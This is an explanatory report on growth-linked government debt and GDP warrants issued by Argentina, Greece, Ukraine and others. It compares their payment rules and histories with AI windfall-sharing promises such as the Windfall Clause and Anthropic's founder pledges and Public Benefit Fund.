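# Growth-Linked Government Debt and Promises to Share AI Windfalls

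## State-contingent government debt and who has issued it

State-contingent debt, usually issued by governments, is debt whose payments depend on a measured outcome, such as economic growth or the price of oil. Igan, Kim and Levy (2022), in *The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments*, trace the idea back to 1863, when the Confederate States of America issued bonds that holders could convert into cotton. They also list a 1956 French bond whose payments followed industrial production. The modern record starts in 1989, and between then and 2015 at least fourteen governments gave their creditors instruments that would pay extra if the country, or one of its main exports, did well. Several paid out large sums, others paid little or nothing, and a few led to long disputes over statistics.

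AI firms and governments have recently made or proposed windfall promises, which are commitments to share unusually large future gains from AI. These promises resemble state-contingent government debt. They have little history of their own, so the closest evidence on how people price, measure, dispute and get out of them comes from finance ministries and their bondholders.

### Bonds, defaults and restructurings

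A government bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The government pays interest on the amount borrowed, called the principal or face amount, usually once or twice a year, and repays the principal on a date set in advance. A ten-year bond of $1,000 at 10 percent pays its owner $100 a year and returns the $1,000 at the end of the tenth year. These amounts stay the same whether the economy grows or shrinks.

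A government defaults when it fails to pay what it owes on time. A company that defaults can go to a bankruptcy court, which can cut its debts. Governments have no such court, so they have to bargain with their creditors. This usually ends in a restructuring, in which the government offers to swap its old bonds for new ones that pay less, later, or both. The creditors' loss is called a haircut, and its size depends heavily on how it is measured. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives two figures for Argentina's restructuring in *State-Contingent Debt Instruments for Sovereigns* (2017). Creditors lost about 30 percent by face amount and about 77 percent by present value, which also counts later payment and lower interest.

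Unlike the fixed $100, the size of a contingent payment is unknown when the parties sign. They agree on a rule for calculating it from some number, most often gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The two main families of these instruments differ in what happens in a bad year.

### Bonds that share the bad years too

A growth-indexed bond pays interest or principal that rises and falls with the issuer's output. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Growth-Indexed Bonds* (2004) gives an example. Suppose investors expect a country to grow 5 percent a year and will lend to it at a fixed 10 percent. The country could instead sell bonds that pay one percentage point more interest for each point of growth above 5 percent and one point less for each point below, plus one extra point to compensate investors for an unfamiliar and less predictable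 asset. The government would then pay 8 percent interest if the economy grew 2 percent, and 14 percent if it grew 8 percent.

The economist Robert Shiller proposed a purer version in 1993. *Sovereign GDP-linked bonds* (Benford, Best and Joy, 2016), a Bank of England paper, describes it as a very long-lived or even perpetual bond with both interest and principal indexed to GDP in current prices. Shiller modelled it on company shares, so a country would pay investors a portion of its GDP, as a firm pays its owners a portion of its earnings. The economist Robert Barro argued in 1995 that a government would ideally index its debt to consumption and public spending, but he thought GDP was more realistic because it is harder for a government to manipulate and easier to measure.

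The argument for such bonds is that they lower a government's interest bill in a recession, when it collects less tax and more people need its help. With ordinary debt the interest bill stays the same, so the government cuts spending or raises taxes, which deepens the recession, and in the worst case it defaults. Mexico went through most of this in 1995, when tax revenue fell by nearly 8 percent after inflation and public spending on health by 17 percent. Borensztein and Mauro (2004) simulated the effect of indexed debt in *The case for GDP-indexed bonds*. Griffith-Jones and Sharma (2006), in *GDP-Indexed Bonds*, report their result for Mexico: if it had indexed half of its government debt, it would have saved about 1.6 percent of GDP in interest that year. (The Council of Economic Advisers, describing the same research, says only half of the external debt was indexed, which would make the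 effect stronger.) On this view, investors should not charge much for this insurance. The earlier paper *Reviving the Case for GDP-Indexed Bonds* points out that growth rates in different countries do not move closely together, so an investor who holds many countries' bonds can offset one country's slump with another's boom.

In *Debt-Stabilizing Properties of GDP-Linked Securities*, Mouabbi, Renne and Sahuc (2024) used data on shares and ordinary bonds to model how investors would price GDP-linked bonds. They found that investors would want about 0.4 percentage points of extra yield. They also expected the bonds' price to drop in recessions, so a government would have to sell more of them to raise the same cash. With a fixed budget surplus, indexed debt did not improve the ratio of debt to GDP in the long run. The surplus needed to hold that ratio steady became easier to predict, but it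 was higher on average.

Both sides rely on simulations because GDP-linked bonds hardly exist. Mouabbi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no government had issued a pure GDP-linked bond. Part of the reason is that no government wants to go first, since the first issuer has to pay a novelty premium, the extra return investors demand on an unfamiliar instrument. When the IMF surveyed issuers in 28 countries, most found their existing kinds of debt adequate and none planned to issue state-contingent debt soon.

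Some governments have issued instruments close to growth-linked debt in ordinary times. In 2013 Portugal began selling certificates to savers whose interest rises with growth, though it guaranteed a minimum and did not let holders trade them. Singapore's instrument was less like debt. After the 2001 recession, it gave lower-income citizens shares that earned 3 percent a year plus the previous year's growth, and never less than 3 percent, according to the IMF's *State-Contingent Debt Instruments for Sovereigns—Annexes* (2017). From 1977 to 1980, Mexico sold bonds backed by oil. Buyers lost money even though oil rose from $22.60 to $32.50 a barrel, because the government converted the dollar price into pesos at an official exchange rate that was worse for them.

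### Warrants that pay only in good years

Governments have used only the second family with foreign creditors. A GDP warrant is a security that pays only if the issuing country's output passes set thresholds, and the holder owes nothing if output falls short. Payments are calculated from a notional, a face amount that the holder never receives.

Governments normally add these warrants to a debt restructuring to persuade creditors to accept a loss, rather than selling them for cash. Cabrillac, Gauvin and Gossé (2017), in *Benefits of GDP-indexed bonds for issuing countries, investors and international financial stability*, compare the arrangement to a "better fortunes" clause, in which the creditor forgives part of the debt now and hopes to be paid more if the debtor recovers. It suits two parties who disagree about the future. If the creditors expect a strong recovery and the finance ministry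 expects a weak one, the creditors can accept the ministry's low offer plus a warrant that they expect to make up some of the difference, while the ministry expects to pay very little on it.

The IMF adds two less flattering reasons. Politicians find it easy to promise money that will fall due only in good times. Governments in a debt crisis also care most about this year's payments and tend to discount distant ones heavily, which has led some to agree to generous terms if the economy does well.

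This family is the closer match to a windfall promise. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, would have AI firms bind themselves in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. In ordinary years the firm would pay nothing, as with a warrant. If the profits never came, nobody outside the firm would lose money, whereas the owner of a growth-indexed bond is paid less when growth is weak. The temptation for the issuer is similar to that with warrants, since a firm that wants goodwill today has good reason to promise a generous share of profits it may never make, and may not think hard about what the promise would cost if it did make them.

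The comparison with windfall promises is imperfect because bondholders gave up a legal claim to full payment in exchange for their warrants, which were contracts that most of them could sell. The public, as the beneficiary of such a promise, often has neither a prior claim nor a contract.

### The issuers

The first wave came out of the debt crisis of the 1980s, when many developing countries could not repay loans from commercial banks. From 1989, under a plan named after US Treasury secretary Nicholas Brady, the banks swapped these loans for tradable bonds and accepted losses. Several of the new bonds came with "value recovery rights", which promised extra payments if the debtor's circumstances improved. Mexico and Venezuela in 1990 and Nigeria in 1992 tied theirs to the price of oil, which largely determined how much foreign currency they earned. Countries without oil mostly used GDP: Costa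 Rica in 1990, Bulgaria in 1993 (according to the IMF) or 1994 (according to Igan and colleagues), and Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1997, soon after its war. Honduras, Côte d'Ivoire, Uruguay and Bolivia also issued such rights. Many of the Brady-era rights later paid significant sums.

Argentina issued state-contingent debt on a larger scale. After defaulting in 2001, it offered in 2005 to exchange new bonds for old ones worth $81.8 billion, according to the Republic of Argentina's *Prospectus Supplement*. Every new bond came with a GDP warrant that would expire in December 2035. Holders of 76 percent of the old debt, about $62 billion, accepted. In 2010 Argentina reopened the offer to those who had refused. Under the terms it set out that year, creditors who swapped their 2005 bonds received no further warrants. The bond-data firm Cbonds puts the 2010 dollar warrants at $2.73 billion.

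It is hard to tell whether the sweetener worked. Creditors dismissed the 2005 warrant at first, but Griffith-Jones and Sharma note that anyone in a hard negotiation has an interest in belittling the other side's offer, and some observers thought the warrant did bring in creditors at the margin. Cohen, Abbas and colleagues (2020) were more doubtful after reviewing the whole record in *The Role of State-Contingent Debt Instruments in Sovereign Debt Restructurings*, finding no clear sign that such instruments had shortened negotiations. Governments had used them in only a few of the more than 50 restructurings of foreign debt since 1990, although those few included some of the largest and most bitter.

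Greece issued its warrants in 2012, at the height of the euro-area debt crisis, in an exchange that cost private bondholders about 54 percent of face amount and 65 percent of present value. Each participant received warrants that could pay until 2042. Ukraine followed in 2015, with war in its east and its economy in deep recession. It cut the face amount of its bonds by 20 percent, or $3.6 billion according to Cohen and colleagues, and gave creditors warrants with a notional equal to that reduction. Grenada restructured the same year and issued unusual bonds that pay more if the state earns well from selling citizenship to investors. They also let it postpone payments after a severe hurricane, so they belong partly to each family.

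After that, the device became less common for a while. Argentina and Ecuador restructured their debts in 2020 without it, but Sri Lanka and Zambia used an altered form of it in their 2024 settlements with bondholders.

The table lists the main issues of state-contingent government debt. The lists from the IMF and Igan and colleagues don't include notional amounts, so a dash marks issues for which the table has no other figure.

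| Issuer | Year | Index | Notional | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1990 | Oil price | — | Bought back in the mid-2000s |
| Venezuela | 1990 | Oil price | — | Still paying in the IMF's 2017 review |
| Nigeria | 1992 | Oil price | — | — |
| Costa Rica | 1990 | GDP | Part of the bond itself | — |
| Bulgaria | 1993 or 1994 | GDP | Part of the bond itself | Bought back early |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1997 | GDP in German prices | — | Still paying in the IMF's 2017 review |
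| Argentina | 2005 | Real GDP | About $62 billion of old debt exchanged | Expire December 2035 |
| Argentina | 2010 | Real GDP | $2.73 billion (dollar warrants only) | Expire December 2035 |
| Greece | 2012 | Real and nominal GDP | — | Bought back early |
| Ukraine | 2015 | Real GDP growth and GDP in dollars | $3.6 billion | Exchanged early |

### The parts of a contingent promise

These instruments differ in almost every detail, but all of them have the same six parts, and so does a windfall promise.

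The *payment rule* sets the trigger, which is the condition that must hold before a payment falls due, and the reference year, whose growth determines whether that condition is met. It also sets the rate at which payments rise and any cap on them. The *price* is what the promise is worth on the day the promisor makes it. Creditors need a rough idea of the price to know how large a loss to accept in return, and the public needs one to judge how much credit a firm deserves for a promise that sounds generous.

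The rule also needs a *measure*, the figure that goes into it, and someone to produce that figure. For a GDP warrant, those people usually work for the debtor, in its national statistical office. If a firm promised a share of its profits, its own accountants would calculate them, perhaps with an auditor checking their work. The measure also needs a precise *definition*, since honest statisticians can produce several different numbers under one name. Bulgaria's bonds lacked one. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the contract named the World Bank as the source for GDP but did not specify whether to count it at market prices or at the cost of production, or whether to adjust for inflation, which was high in Bulgaria.

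*Enforcement* is whatever makes an unwilling promisor pay, whether a court, a need to borrow again, or public anger. Investors in emerging-market debt told the IMF they preferred contracts under New York or English law, which keep disputes out of the debtor's courts.

The last part is the *exit*. A promise can end when its term runs out, when payments reach a cap, or when the two sides agree to exchange it for something else. Some contracts also include a call option, which lets the issuer buy the security back at a price set in the contract. Bulgaria's bonds had one, and when growth passed the threshold for extra payments, the government called the bonds and did not pay the extra.

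## What AI firms have promised or been asked to promise

No AI firm has publicly signed a Windfall Clause, but the proposal includes a full payment rule, which makes it easier to judge the looser promises that firms have made since.

### The clause and its brackets

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea in a few lines of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A firm could pay profits to its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling (he suggested a trillion dollars a year) and share everything above it evenly among all of humanity.

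O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into a proposed contract in *The Windfall Clause*. The firm would sign with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. Profit, measured before tax, would count as a windfall once it reached about 1 percent of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. They preferred a percentage to a fixed sum like Bostrom's because AI might make the world economy grow very fast, and a profit that is enormous today could be modest in a much larger economy.

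The schedule works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. It is an illustration, not a firm proposal. The last column of the table shows what a firm with profits of 2 percent of gross world product would owe.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit inside the bracket | Owed by a firm earning 2% of gross world product |
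|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of gross world product |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% of gross world product |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | Nothing, as its profits stop short of this bracket |
| Total | | 0.209% of gross world product |

That total is a little over 10 percent of the firm's profit. In a world economy of $100 trillion, the firm would earn $2 trillion and give away $209 billion. Of that, $200 billion would come from the half of its profit above 1 percent of gross world product. A firm earning exactly 1 percent of gross world product would give away less than 1 percent of its profit.

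The 1 percent rate roughly matches what a typical large American company gives to charity, and the 20 percent rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to make small payments before any windfall arrived. A firm that had paid for years would find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor could learn its job while the sums were small. They also wanted the total to climb without a sudden jump, so that earning more would never leave a firm with less. Bostrom's version is weaker here, since a firm at his ceiling would gain nothing from another dollar of profit.

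Based on 2018 profits, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket, and Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of gross world product. World output has since passed $110 trillion, so payments would now begin at somewhat more than $110 billion of annual profit, a level that both Apple and Alphabet have reached. They would owe 1 percent of the excess, a small amount for either company. No company's profits are close to 1 percent of gross world product.

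### What signing would cost

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from AI by 2060. (All sums are in 2010 dollars.) They used a forecast of $268 trillion for the world economy in 2060, so the firm's share would be a little under the 2 percent in the example above. It would owe $488 billion a year, and they assumed for simplicity that it would owe this forever. Discounted to 2019 at 10 percent a year, the payments are worth about $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance that they ever start gives an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

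The figure is a rough estimate. It was calculated by multiplying payments by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1 and gives nearly $1.1 billion. Timing and probability matter much more. If the same payments began after 20 years instead of 41, the original method would give $5.9 billion, and also raising the probability from 1 percent to 10 percent would give $59 billion.

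The promise has a low expected cost only for a firm that signs early and thinks the windfall unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to become less willing to sign as a windfall began to look likely, and concluded that signing is, if anything, evidence that a firm does not expect to become enormous. Some finance ministries were in a similar position when they issued GDP warrants tied to growth they did not expect.

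The low expected cost also matters legally. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, where many large American firms are, have to act in the company's interest, and a court looks at what a decision was worth when the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Earlier that year investors had put the whole company's value at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from the options, and nobody concludes from this that the grant was improper. (That argument shows only that directors may sign. Whether anyone could make the firm pay is a separate matter.)

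In return, the firm would hope for goodwill from customers, easier recruitment of researchers who care about such things, and less risk that a government would tax it heavily or nationalise it. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, had a motive like the last of these in 1946. It had made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits had become a political liability, so it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

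### Whether investors would go elsewhere

A firm that signs must compete for investment with firms that have not. Given two similar AI firms, investors would prefer the one that keeps all its profits, so the firm that signed would have less capital and a smaller chance of winning the AI race. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern.

*The Windfall Clause* tentatively suggests letting firms meet the obligation in shares instead of cash. The distributor could receive stock options, or bonds that convert into shares only when a windfall arrives. Its shares would carry no votes. The firm could then sell new investors preferred shares with a claim on windfall profits that ranks ahead of the distributor's. The paper concedes that a firm might have to amend its charter to do this, and that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it creates bad incentives that can't be avoided.

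Paying in shares rather than cash makes little difference by itself, because either way a $1 billion obligation makes the firm's existing owners $1 billion poorer. A firm that owes cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes shares can hand them over and then buy the same amount back on the market.

The ranking helps new investors by shielding their money from the clause, but it also creates a loophole. Suppose a young firm signs when it has 100 shares and later sells 300 exempt ones. The clause then applies to only a quarter of its profits, so the effective rate falls from 20 percent to 5 percent. AI firms raise money so often that this could happen without anyone meaning to cheat.

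The objection gets stronger as a windfall becomes more likely, which is also when the public would most want the clause in force. If signing really costs $649 million, investors in a firm worth hundreds of billions will hardly notice. But if they think a windfall is likely, the clause costs them enough to give them a reason to leave.

A tax on windfall profits would avoid much of this, since it would fall on every firm in the country that levied it. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper that preceded the report, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that taxation might be better overall. They suggest that a clause could release a firm from its obligations if the clause and tax together became too heavy a burden. They also see two advantages in a clause, which could pay people outside the firm's home country and depends on persuading individual firms instead of political majorities.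 No firm has agreed to one so far, so the second advantage has had little effect.

### What exists in 2026

OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 research, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address on the report, but OpenAI has not signed either. Firms and their owners have made other promises instead. The best documented are at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it had to put many of its terms in writing before it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

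#### A recipient without a donor

An appendix to the 2020 report sketches three ways to distribute a windfall, one of which is called the Windfall Trust. A nonprofit now uses that name. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, a web page from a group that campaigns on AI risk, the nonprofit aims to build a social safety net open to everyone in the world, to soften the effects of joblessness caused by AI. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, describes a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise that income floor over time.

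This settles, at least on paper, whether to divide the money equally among states, by population, or in favour of poorer countries, a choice that O'Keefe and colleagues had left open. Deric Cheng, who writes for the trust, describes it as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition to AI. Its visible work consists of articles and a newsletter. It may one day distribute the money well, but no signatory is obliged to give it anything.

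#### Personal pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, in which he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), which valued the pledge at the price from the last private funding round. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the listing, the pledge comes to $112 billion, the figure given in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

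The pledges are worded much more weakly in Anthropic's S-1, the document a US firm files before it sells shares to the public, than the headline number suggests. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Most of their shares may also be locked up for as long as a year after the listing, so it is too early to learn much from whether they give.

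People sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. When Google listed in 2004, it announced that it intended to give its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits, and it followed through in 2005. The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched for billionaires, is also non-binding. The Founders Pledge is stricter and, as O’Keefe and colleagues describe it, binds technology entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares. Anthropic's founders chose to make a non-binding pledge instead.

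Their pledge also doesn't change who controls the company. The founders jointly cast 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share. Sataua notes that a founder needs to keep only 2 percent of the shares he or she had at the listing to retain a say in that vote, so each could give away 98 percent without losing influence. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the same gap in their own clause, which would share the profits of advanced AI but not control of it.

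#### A company fund

Anthropic has gone further and moved shares into its Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October 2026. Canelakes puts the contribution at 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, counting shares it has yet to issue. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic wrote in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board could put in another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline.

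TechCrunch reported that this baseline is the listing price, which would set the first trigger near $124.50 a share. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* that by December 4 the shares stood about 45 percent above the listing price, or close to $120, so the board may face the choice soon. The second trigger would be $166 if the second step is half of the baseline, or about $187 if it is half of the first trigger price.

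The Fund resembles a variant that O'Keefe and colleagues thought especially promising, in which a firm's obligation depends on its market value instead of its profit. Managers cannot easily push down their company's market value to reduce what it owes without upsetting shareholders, but a firm might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered having firms pay in shares.

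Anthropic's case shows how much it matters whether a promise is based on profits or shares. The company would owe nothing under the 2020 brackets even if all of its $16.3 billion in revenue from the first half of 2026 had been profit. But the Fund's shares are already worth tens of billions of dollars, because investors have paid for profits they expect later.

Unlike a GDP warrant, the Fund's growth rule lets the board decide whether to add shares if Anthropic's value passes $124.50 a share. Anthropic also wholly owns the Fund, which it set up as a company rather than a charity for flexibility, so no outside beneficiary has a claim even on the first 5 percent. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It has promised more detail on governance and the value milestones but has given no timetable for payouts.

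#### Charters

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could meet this duty without sharing any particular amount of money. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) warned that pressure to deliver profits after the stock market listing would test the company's commitment.

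The charter matters more for who decides whether to add shares to the Fund. Anthropic's board makes that decision, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the directors. The company intends the trustees to have no financial stake. This arrangement makes the board's discretion easier to trust than a founder's word alone. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

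#### Contracts and written terms

Anthropic's offer to match the shares its employees pledge to charity is one of the few windfall promises with detailed written terms. Under plan documents filed with its S-1, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. About half of its employees take part. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share.

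Charities will still have to wait, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds and may take even longer to reach working charities, because these charitable accounts have no yearly payout requirement.

OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, holds a warrant that entitles it to more company shares if a condition is met. This is the closest any AI firm has come to issuing a GDP warrant. The public would gain a direct claim only if a government took a stake in an AI firm on its behalf.

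## The payment rule: thresholds, rates and caps

No firm has ever had to apply the Windfall Clause's payment rule, so any faults in it have not affected a payment. Argentina, Greece and Ukraine were bound by the payment rules of their GDP-linked warrants for ten years or more. In the IMF working paper *How to Evaluate GDP-Linked Warrants*, Miyajima (2006) argued that a warrant's trigger should be easy to identify and its payments easy to calculate. The three large warrants are less simple, but each rule fits in a few lines.

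### Argentina: a share of output above a fixed path

The Republic of Argentina's *Euro-Denominated GDP-Linked Security*, the contract for the euro warrants, lists a "base case" level of real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) for each year from 2005 to 2034. Base case growth is 4.3 percent in 2005 and slows to a steady 3 percent a year from 2015.

Argentina's economy ministry chose the 3 percent growth figure. Sebastián Katz, who supervised its projections, explained why in evidence to an English court (Picken 2023, *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*). Argentina had grown by about 3 percent a year on average over the twentieth century, and Katz thought that was a reasonable upper limit for long-term commitments. Some creditors expected 4.5 or 5 percent, and the warrant was a way to settle the disagreement.

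Argentina owes a payment for a reference year only if that year passes three tests:

- Real GDP is above the base case for that year.
- Real GDP grew faster that year than the base case did.
- The payment does not take the total over the warrant's life above 48 percent of the notional.

The amount is then:

> Payment = N × 0.015387 × 5% × P × (Y − B) ÷ e

N is the holder's notional in euros. Y is real GDP and B is the base case, both in billions of 1993 pesos. P is the GDP deflator, a price index that converts 1993 pesos into current ones, and e is the number of pesos per euro in roughly the last two weeks of the reference year. The contract's term for P × (Y − B) is "excess GDP".

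The coefficient 0.015387 divides the money among the holders. The Republic of Argentina's 2005 offer covered €65 billion of old debt at the offer's exchange rate, and 0.015387 is 1 divided by 65 (more exactly, 64.99). If every creditor had accepted, they would together have received 5 percent of excess GDP. Since 76 percent accepted in 2005, their joint share was closer to 3.8 percent. With excess GDP of 100 billion pesos and four pesos to the euro, a holder with a notional of €1,000 would receive €19.23.

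### Greece: two tests and a low ceiling

The 2012 offer document, a copy of which the Greek newspaper Proto Thema put online, promised yearly payments of up to 1 percent of the notional. Greece would owe one only if its nominal GDP (output at current prices) and its real growth both passed set thresholds:

> Payment = s × N, where s is at most 1%, if G > G\* and g > g\*

N is again the notional, G is nominal GDP and g is real growth, with thresholds G\* and g\*. QWAFAFEW Boston's *Market Implied GDP* (2018), a presentation to a society of finance professionals, lists the thresholds. For 2014 they were €210.10 billion and 2.35 percent. The nominal threshold rose every year to €255.88 billion in 2019, while the growth threshold rose to 2.9 percent in 2015 and then fell to 2.5 percent. From 2020 they were fixed at €266.47 billion and 2 percent.

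The notional also falls to zero by the end of the warrant's life. *Exotic securities* (2012), a post on the investor's blog Value and Opportunity, puts the sum of the maximum annual payments at 18.62 percent of the original notional. Cbonds puts the notional at €62.4 billion, so Greece could never have owed more than about €624 million in one year or €11.6 billion in total.

### Ukraine: a share of each year's growth

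Ukraine's Ministry of Finance's *Listing Prospectus*, from February 2016, has no long-term path to compare output with. The payment depends on how much the economy grew since the year before:

> If g is 3% or less: nothing
>
> If g is between 3% and 4%: 15% × V × (g − 3%)
>
> If g is above 4%: 15% × V × 1% + 40% × V × (g − 4%)

Here g is real growth in the reference year and V is the previous year's output at the reference year's prices. At 6 percent growth, the payment is 0.15 percent of V for the lower band plus 0.8 percent for the upper one. Ukraine scales the total down if it has issued fewer warrants than the contract allows. It then converts the sum into dollars at the average exchange rate for the 60 days before the calculation. Because it makes the calculation more than a year after the reference year ends, a fall in the hryvnia in the meantime reduces the dollar payment.

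Ukraine also owed nothing if its nominal GDP was below $125.4 billion. The payment for each reference year from 2019 to 2023 could not exceed 1 percent of GDP. Payments for 2024 to 2038 had no annual or total cap.

Paraschiy (2015), in *Valuating the debt operation’s value recovery instrument*, a study for the investment bank Concorde Capital, pointed to this lack of a total limit as the main difference from the other two warrants. (It also gives the Greek ceiling as 1 percent of GDP. The offer document puts it at 1 percent of the notional, which is about a quarter as much.)

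### One economy under all three rules

Suppose an economy starts with output 10 percent above Argentina's base case, and the base case then rises by 3 percent a year. The economy is well above the minimum sizes in the Greek and Ukrainian contracts, prices rise by 2 percent a year, and every eligible creditor has taken the warrants. In successive years, the economy grows by 2.9 percent, grows by 3.1 percent, shrinks by 15 percent and grows by 10 percent. The table shows what the government would owe for each year as a share of that year's GDP. The Greek column shows the maximum payment the contract allows, assuming the full €62.4 billion notional and a GDP of about €330 billion.

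| Year | Real growth | Argentina's rule | Greece's rule (at most) | Ukraine's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | Nothing | 0.2% | Nothing |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.45% | 0.2% | 0.015% |
| 3 | −15% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 | 10% | Nothing | 0.2% | 2.3% (1% under the early ceiling) |

Greece's growth threshold is only 2 percent, so years 1 and 2 look the same under its rule. The other two columns differ widely in years 2 and 4.

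### The jump at the Argentine threshold

Growth rises by 0.2 percentage points between year 1 and year 2. In a $500 billion economy, the payment rises from zero to about $2.3 billion under the Argentine rule and to about $73 million under the Ukrainian one.

The difference arises because growth in a single year decides whether Argentina pays, but the amount is a share of the whole gap between output and the base case, which may have built up over many good years. Under Ukraine's rule, growth above 3 percent determines both whether the country pays and how much, so growth just over the threshold leads to a small payment.

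According to Picken, Argentina's early drafts included only the test on the level of output. The negotiators added the growth test when they saw that Argentina might otherwise have to pay in a year of weak growth, as long as output was still above the base case. The test worked as intended in 2009 and 2012, when output was well above the base case but the economy grew by only 0.85 and 1.9 percent, and Argentina owed nothing. But it also meant that a very small difference in growth could cost holders a full year's payment. They received nothing for 2013 because growth fell about 0.3 percentage points short, a shortfall that some holders disputed in court.

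Payments under Ukraine's rule also jump when GDP passes the required minimum. At 6 percent growth, a country would owe nothing with a GDP of $125 billion but about $1.1 billion with a GDP of $126 billion.

Ukraine's finance ministry thought it unrealistic to reach that size by 2019. Its debt negotiator, Vitaliy Lisovenko, told Paraschiy that dollar GDP would have to rise 47 percent in four years to pass $125.4 billion. The test uses current prices, so Paraschiy thought that high inflation and a fairly steady exchange rate could carry Ukraine past the threshold even with slow real growth. He was right, and Ukraine owed a payment for 2019, the first reference year.

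### Recovery that counts as new prosperity

In year 4 of the example, the economy is 6.5 percent smaller than in year 2. Under Ukraine's rule the government would still owe 2.3 percent of GDP, by far the largest payment in the table. Under Argentina's rule it would owe nothing, because output remains below the base case.

Ukraine's output fell by almost 30 percent in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion, so the economy had to grow by about 40 percent to return to its 2021 size. George and Jones reported for Reuters that it grew 5.3 percent in 2023. The economy was still only about three-quarters of its 2021 size, but under the original formula Ukraine would have owed about 0.64 percent of GDP. Ukraine had by then persuaded warrant holders to accept a lower ceiling of 0.5 percent of GDP for that year, as Interfax (2025) reported, and the payment came to $665 million.

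In 2015 the ministry thought that if the war in the east ended quickly, fast growth would come either before 2019, when no payments were possible, or between 2019 and 2023, when the original 1 percent ceiling applied. It expected growth to stay below 3 percent after that. The 2022 invasion pushed the likely rebound into those later years, which had no ceiling.

The ministry later calculated that the warrants could cost between $6 billion and $20 billion from 2025 to 2041, according to UNN's *Will save the state billions of dollars in the post-war period*. It used the estimate to defend a deal to eliminate the warrants, so it had reason to stress the upper end. Still, under the formula, a single year of 10 percent growth in a $200 billion economy would cost about $4.6 billion if Ukraine had issued every warrant the contract allowed.

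This can happen without a collapse. Paraschiy compared several growth paths for Ukraine that all averaged 3.5 percent a year from 2021 to 2038. If growth was the same every year, Ukraine would pay $3.5 billion in total. If the economy twice went through a year of zero growth followed by a year of 7.1 percent growth, the total would be $9.7 billion. With three such episodes, it would be $12.5 billion.

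The reason is the 40 percent band. Two years of 3.5 percent growth cost a total of 0.15 percent of output. A year of no growth followed by one of 7.1 percent costs 1.39 percent, about nine times as much, even though the economy ends up the same size. Ukrainian officials had assumed steady growth when they argued that the warrants would be cheap.

Argentina's base case protects the issuer well against paying for a recovery, but only if the collapse comes after the base case is set. Argentina was still recovering from its 2002 depression when it issued the warrants, and the base case allowed for only a little catch-up growth. The rest of the recovery counted as excess GDP. An issuer that sets its baseline soon after a crisis is therefore promising to pay investors for the recovery.

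### What the three governments paid

Argentina paid far more than the other two. Picken puts the total since 2005 at about $10 billion, which probably covers the warrants in all currencies, although the case concerned only those in euros. Argentina paid nothing for 2009 or 2012, so the payments were for 2005 to 2008, 2010 and 2011. They came to at most about a sixth of the notional, well short of the 48 percent cap.

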